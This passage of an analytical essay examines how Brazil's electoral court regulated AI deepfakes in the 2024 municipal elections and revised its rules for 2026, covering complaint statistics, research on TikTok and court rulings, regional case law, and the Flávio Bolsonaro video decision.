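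If the platform refused or did not answer, the TSE's president could order removal, provided there was already a decision on similar facts. This gave Cármen Lúcia a quick way to deal with old claims about the voting machines, but it was of little use against a new deepfake of a local candidate, because no court would have ruled on it yet. She inherited the procedure from Moraes. The TSE had adopted it on 27 May, in the last full week of his presidency.

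The TSE also signed memoranda with Google, Meta, TikTok, Kwai, LinkedIn, Telegram and X. According to the TSE's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* (2024), the platforms mainly displayed official voting information, trained court staff and reviewed complaints. Meta sent election messages to its Brazilian users and offered the court access to a tool for searching its ad archive. Meta also gave "special attention" to labelling AI images, though the TSE reported no figures for this. TikTok visited seven regional courts to explain its policies.

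X signed in August but was offline in Brazil from 30 August to 8 October. Moraes had ordered its suspension at the STF, in a case separate from the TSE's election work. Brazilians therefore lost access to one of the country's main networks for political argument for the last five weeks before the first round.

Between 4 June and 27 October the alert system received 5,250 complaints:

| What the TSE did with the alerts | Number |
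|---|---|
| Archived them as incomplete or outside the programme's scope | 1,972 |
| Sent them to regional courts | 1,287 |
| Sent them to platforms, mostly WhatsApp | 2,127 |

The three figures add up to more than the total, so some alerts must have gone to both a court and a platform. São Paulo's regional court received a third of the local cases. Police, prosecutors and other public bodies followed up on at least 70 alerts.

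The same system had received 43,559 complaints in 2022, according to the strategic plan. The large drop in 2024 reveals little about AI, because 2022 was a presidential election with sustained attacks on the voting machines. The 2024 totals do not separate AI content from other falsehoods or show how many complaints were justified. They also do not show whether disinformation fell or public trust rose, which were among the plan's measures of success.

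### "A surprise" in October

In the week before the first round, Cármen Lúcia was still warning that AI disinformation could "contaminate" or "compromise" that year's election, Correio Braziliense (2024) reported. She also set up a permanent observatory on political violence. On 5 October, the eve of the vote, she said in a national broadcast that the voting machines were secure and that democracy needs people who think differently, according to Brasil de Fato.

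After the vote on 6 October, she said that the low use of AI to manipulate information had been a surprise. Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that she credited the TSE's resolutions with curbing abuses but still wanted AI and platforms regulated. After the run-offs of 27 October, Correio da Manhã (2024) reported her message that disinformation and violence had not prevailed. Correio Braziliense (2025) recalled that, in summing up the election that month, she spoke of "a climate of tranquillity" and very few incidents. That description fits the voting better than the campaign, given that she had just created an observatory on violence.

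So she thought the feared wave had not come, at least by the first round. Her explanation is plausible, because a candidate who can lose office over a clip has a good reason not to post it. But her surprise suggests she had not expected the rules to work so well. There would also have been little visible AI if few campaigns had ever planned to use deepfakes, or if the fakes circulated in private WhatsApp groups where nobody reported them. The absence of X may also have helped. Separating these explanations would require comparing the election with a similar one that had no ban, or finding evidence that campaigns had dropped plans because of the ban. She cited neither kind of evidence in the remarks the press reported.

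The result did not change her mind about regulation. In June 2025 she joined the STF's eight-justice majority on platform liability. On 2 March 2026, while she was still president, the TSE adopted the resolution that its *Inteligência Artificial e Eleições* lists as its current rule on AI.

Six weeks later she gave a lecture in São Paulo, which Fundação FHC reported in *Justice Cármen Lúcia on Democracy, Distrust and the Supreme Court* (2026). She said AI, climate change and Indigenous rights were among the unprecedented issues for which "our old legal toolkit is no longer enough." She also argued that organised political interests had increasingly captured the debate about free expression online.

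This sounds less confident than her verdict of October 2024, although she was now talking about the law in general rather than one election. In her inaugural speech, she had presented serious information as the remedy for lies. In 2026, she said that people had stopped trusting institutions and one another, partly because of social media, and that there was "no ready-made answer." She advised judges to get out of Brasília and listen, since people trust what they understand.

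## What the 2024 campaign showed and how the rules changed for 2026

Moraes had warned that a convincing fake could reach millions of people before its victim could deny it, and Cármen Lúcia had warned that AI disinformation could compromise the 2024 election. Researchers looked for evidence on TikTok during the campaign and in the rulings of the regional electoral courts, which hear appeals from local election judges.

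### Twenty videos on TikTok

In *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, Santano describes a search of short TikTok videos by Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election-observation group she coordinates. The search covered 4 September to 28 October 2024, the day after the run-offs. She expected to find little use of AI, and more humour and satire than deception.

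The observers followed 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media channels. They also searched TikTok for terms such as "deepfakes" combined with "election", and worked with a separate project that was tracking AI. They ran the suspicious videos through TrueMedia, a free tool that estimates how likely a video is to contain AI. This left 20 suspected AI videos, most of them humorous or satirical. Santano considered none of them to have had a broad impact.

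The result agrees with Cármen Lúcia's remark in October 2024 that the low use of AI had surprised her, but it is weak evidence. Santano acknowledges that no tool collects AI content automatically, so the selection depended partly on people's judgement. The keyword search was also better at finding satire than deception, which favoured Santano's hypothesis. A video that mentions deepfakes is likely to be a joke or a comment about them, and someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to use the word. Santano doesn't report how many videos the 975 accounts posted, so the 20 cannot be turned into a rate.

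She limited the search to TikTok because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. Researchers had used that tool to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and they needed Meta's approval to use its replacement. Nobody in the project could read messages in private WhatsApp groups either.

Santano's data cannot support her conclusion that the TSE's rules were initially effective, because a campaign without a deepfake ban might have produced the same 20 videos. Her warning that satire can also be harmful is more persuasive. Some of the clips suggested a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, rival candidates for mayor of São Paulo. Santano thought these clips fell outside the rules on campaign advertising but might still breach the Electoral Code's provisions on political violence against women.

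### What reached the regional courts

Court records show more activity. For *Construindo Consensos*, a study from the Brasília institute IDP, Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) searched the TSE's case-law site and the legal database Jusbrasil for "deepfake" and its variants. They found 57 regional rulings made under the new rules up to 19 September 2024 and examined 56; the other was under seal.

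By their count, 51 of the 57 cases concerned posts from before the official campaign opened on 16 August, and only two concerned posts made during it. Most of the disputes therefore came from months that Santano's search did not cover. The cut-off date explains some of this imbalance, because a case about a post from late August had to go through a local judge and an appeal within a few weeks to appear in the sample.

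The number of rulings is a poor measure of the number of deepfakes. One of the Pernambuco cases was about insulting hashtags, and the court never examined the party's allegation that the post also contained a deepfake. The search, however, missed every dispute that ended with a local judge. Caballero and colleagues also found that the public database of TSE decisions promised in the 2024 resolution was still empty when they finished.

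Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, searched regional appeal rulings from 1 March to 31 December 2024 for "artificial intelligence" and got 310 results. The figure is higher mainly because the search term is broader and the period longer. Many of these rulings did not discuss the AI rules. They chose eight with fuller reasoning, so their article shows how judges argued but not how often they enforced the ban.

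### The mayor as Ken and the grandfather in Uberlândia

In July 2024 the regional court of São Paulo unanimously rejected an appeal by the local branch of the MDB, Mayor Ricardo Nunes's party, which had sued over a video Tabata Amaral posted before the campaign. The video put the face of Nunes, who was seeking re-election, on the character Ken in a scene from the film *Barbie*.

A month later, the regional court of Minas Gerais considered a video from Uberlândia that showed a candidate for deputy mayor hugging his late grandfather, a former four-term mayor. The video marked the grandfather's birthday and included a notice that it was made with AI. The court ordered its immediate removal, although it accepted that the video might not have misled anyone or affected the election.

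The judges disagreed about which question to answer first. Brazilian law lets would-be candidates announce their plans and praise themselves before 16 August, as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. The São Paulo court applied this rule first. Amaral's video asked nobody to vote for or against Nunes, so the judges treated it as political criticism, outside the election rules and therefore outside the deepfake ban. They added that nobody could think the mayor had left politics to become Barbie's boyfriend.

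The Minas Gerais court reasoned that because campaigns may not use deepfakes, a would-be candidate may not use them earlier either, even in a video that doesn't ask for votes. This reading is closer to the text of the resolution, which covers deepfakes of dead people, labelled deepfakes and the months before the campaign. It also led the court to remove an affectionate birthday video that disclosed how it was made.

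São Paulo's approach protects satire better and still gives politicians some protection before August. Under earlier TSE rulings, a post can count as unlawful early campaigning if it spreads a known falsehood about a rival or seriously damages their honour, so a realistic fake confession would still be illegal. But in practice the approach returns the rule to something like the January 2024 draft, before Cármen Lúcia added the deepfake ban.

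Caballero and colleagues also describe a middle position, in which judges punish deepfakes that spread falsehoods. In Pernambuco, for example, the regional court upheld a fine over a video doctored to show the state assembly booing a would-be mayor. The researchers counted 14 cases, about a quarter of the total, in which courts found that the content was not electoral. Electoral courts have no jurisdiction over such content, even if the fake is convincing.

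Even judges in the same state could rule differently on a joke. In Icatu, Maranhão, someone shared a fake news bulletin in which television presenter William Bonner announced that councillors missing for over three years had been found. The regional court treated it as protected satire. Rosário and Pereira (2024), in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, consider the ruling a landmark. They stress that the deepfake was rudimentary, did not ask people to vote against anyone and contained no claim that its makers knew to be false.

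The same court ruled against a video from Santa Luzia, another town in the state. The video used AI audio to make local politicians introduce themselves as members of a *quadrilha*, a word for both a June festival dance and a criminal gang, and "confess" to wanting to live off the town hall. The judges said that lawyers might find the editing crude, but that the audience was a town of about 45,000 voters with varied levels of schooling. The different outcomes make some sense, since mocking councillors for being absent is milder than faking a confession of corruption. The court's remark about the audience is harder to apply, because a judge has little evidence about what a town will believe, and guessing from its size is a bit insulting.

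### How many people make a fake public?

Article 9-C does not say that a deepfake must reach a minimum number of people. Many judges added that condition for WhatsApp, relying on older rulings that treat small groups as private conversation. Caballero and colleagues found that the potential to spread was crucial in all 21 of the messaging cases they analysed. The following rulings show how this worked:

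| Regional court | What circulated | Reach | Result | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina | A video with false statements attributed to a candidate | A private group | No penalty | Caballero and colleagues |
| Goiás | An alleged early attack on a rival | A group of 108, in a city of over 150,000 voters | No penalty | Caballero and colleagues |
| Sergipe | A candidate's faked voice praising an opponent | No proof of wide circulation | No penalty | Leite and Azeredo |
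| Pernambuco | A councillor's statement, edited to change whom he supported | Groups with 308 members in total | Unlawful | Caballero and colleagues |
| Maranhão | A would-be mayor's faked voice | An open group of over 700 | Unlawful | Leite and Azeredo |

The condition keeps judges out of family chats, but it is a poor measure of harm. Someone can post the same clip in thirty small groups, and a victim with a screenshot from only one will seem to have a minor complaint. Researchers cannot see most of this traffic either, so a fake that stayed in private groups could escape both the studies and the penalties.

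Caballero and colleagues found no regional rulings on sexual deepfakes, but this is poor evidence that there was little abuse. The press had reported at least three cases under investigation, involving the mayor of Bauru, a council candidate in Rio de Janeiro and a candidate for mayor of São Paulo. The researchers suggest that investigations may have been slow, that victims may have feared more damage from complaining, and that it is hard to prove who made or shared the images. In a Paraná case about a fake that was not sexual, the court refused to accept screenshots of a WhatsApp group as proof of who was responsible.

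### Crude fakes are easier to prove

In Ipojuca, Pernambuco, two people fined R$20,000 for sharing manipulated videos argued that no expert had shown they made the videos. The judge who drafted the appeal ruling replied that sharing them was enough. She also saw no need for an expert to confirm the manipulation, because the editing was so rough that anyone could notice the fake voices.

The regional court of Minas Gerais required stronger evidence in a case with much heavier penalties. A local judge had barred a council candidate from running for office for eight years, fined her R$50,000 and ordered that she lose her mandate if she took up a seat as a substitute. The regional court overturned the judgment because no expert had examined the audio. Its rapporteur could hear signs of cutting but could not say with certainty that AI had altered the recording.

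Together, these rulings make the heaviest penalties hardest to impose for the fakes most likely to deceive people, which creates an incentive to make fakes more convincing. A clumsy fake is easy to prove, but a good one may require an expert report, which takes more time than a campaign has.

Leite and Azeredo raise the opposite problem, in which a politician calls a genuine recording fake. Suppose an old video shows a candidate opposing a policy they now support. The candidate tells the platform that the video is unlabelled AI, and the platform removes it to avoid liability under article 9-E. Voters lose accurate information, and the person who posted the video never gets to reply. Leite and Azeredo propose giving that person 12 or 24 hours to respond, except in evident cases such as incitement to violence. That would protect authentic recordings, but a deepfake posted on the eve of the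 vote could stay online until the polls closed.

### A definition that follows the technique

The 2024 rules treat AI content differently depending on its format and how it was made, even when the effect on voters is similar. This made more sense when faking a video usually meant altering a real one. In the Pernambuco case about the booing, the judges could compare the original with the doctored version. A generator can now produce the whole scene from a written description, so there may be no original to find and no real person whose words have been changed.

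Suppose a party wants to show a cheering crowd that never gathered. It risks breaking the deepfake ban if it uses an AI video, but not if it uses a labelled AI picture or a film with actors, even though voters would see an enthusiastic crowd in all three.

Judges have already struggled to decide what counts as a deepfake. In Mato Grosso do Sul, a councillor used a synthetic voice to narrate a video mocking the potholes in Bela Vista. The regional court held that turning text into speech was not enough to make a deepfake, which it understood as combined or swapped images that look authentic. This is sensible, but the resolution does not require a deepfake to look authentic.

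Courts also had to decide whether content made without AI was misleading. Leite and Azeredo describe a case in Pranchita, Paraná, where a party added its logos and candidates to real photographs of an Independence Day parade. The court found a breach of the general ban on manipulated content because the posts implied that the people in the pictures supported the party. In São Paulo, by contrast, Ricardo Nunes's campaign was allowed to show Pablo Marçal behind bars because the court considered the image a simple overlay that would not mislead anyone. Both rulings depended on what a viewer would believe, whereas the deepfake ban, read literally, applies regardless of that.

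Leite and Azeredo also criticise the phrase "significantly modified" in the definition of synthetic content, because the TSE never explained how much editing is significant. A more precise threshold would help with altered recordings but not with content generated from scratch, where the harder question is why an invented voter should be treated like a cloned politician. The broad definition also simplified the judges' work less than it could have, because many of them still considered what voters would believe.

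### The March 2026 revision

The TSE revised its AI rules through Resolution 23.755 on 2 March 2026, near the end of Cármen Lúcia's presidency. The changes included a ban, close to the vote, on new AI content showing candidates or public figures.

The timing addresses the strongest part of Moraes's argument. If a fake appears three weeks before an election, the victim can deny it, journalists can check it and a judge can order its removal, but on the last day there may be no time for any of this. With a deadline, the judge also doesn't have to decide whether a clip is satire or could affect the result.

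The ban on new AI material keeps campaigns from posting some harmless content, such as a labelled AI illustration of a candidate, when voters are paying most attention. Someone still has to prove that AI made the content. Because the ban covers only new material, people also have a reason to post a fake shortly before it starts and let others forward it. The revision did not settle what counts as a deepfake, and that question reached the TSE within months.

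### The AI Bolsonaro

Kassio Nunes Marques, who was on the court when it adopted the ban in 2024, succeeded Cármen Lúcia as president. He faced his first major test on AI when the Liberal Party (PL) held its convention for Senator Flávio Bolsonaro and showed an AI video simulating the senator's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro. The Workers' Party (PT) asked the TSE to punish Flávio Bolsonaro for the video (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*).

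Moraes, who had left the TSE two years earlier, also made a demand about the video, acting from the STF. Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026) reported on 30 July that three members of the TSE considered this interference, because they thought the matter concerned the October election and so belonged to the electoral court. Their complaint was about jurisdiction, so it does not show whether they thought the video was lawful.

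Two days before the campaign opened, *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (Fuzeira, 2026) reported that the judges also disagreed about how far the ban itself reached and were unsure what penalties to apply. Nunes Marques put the case on the agenda for 1 September. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that more than 50 other cases could depend on the ruling, including some about simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls.

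TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reported that the court voted four to three not to impose a fine. According to Correio do Povo's *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito*, the majority followed the rapporteur, Nunes Marques, and adopted three criteria for an illegal deepfake. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains that the content must be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, aim to alter a person's image or voice, and be electoral advertising.

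The Bolsonaro video did not meet the last of these criteria. The majority held that showing it at the convention was not electoral advertising, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026). Brazilian election law distinguishes advertising aimed at voters from advertising within a party, and a convention is formally a meeting where the party chooses its candidates. But conventions are also staged for cameras, and a clip can reach far more voters than attend. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, which did not limit the ban to the official campaign.

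The realism requirement brings the TSE closer to the São Paulo judges than to those in Minas Gerais. The Ken video would clearly be lawful under it. The grandfather's hug might still be a deepfake if it looked real and the court considered it advertising. An authorised clone of a candidate's own voice in a campaign message would still be at risk, because the three criteria do not make consent a defence. A video of an invented voter is less certain, since it is not obvious whose image or voice it alters.

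The new test gives satirists more room and makes the ban easier to justify, because the ban is meant to stop voters mistaking a fake for a recording. But the test also raises again the question from Santa Luzia of which viewers a fake has to convince. In Ipojuca, the clip was so rough that expert evidence was unnecessary. Under the new test, that roughness could help the defence show that the clip was not realistic enough to be a deepfake. Such a clip could still break the separate ban on manipulated falsehoods, but only if the judge found that it was untrue or out of context and could damage the election.
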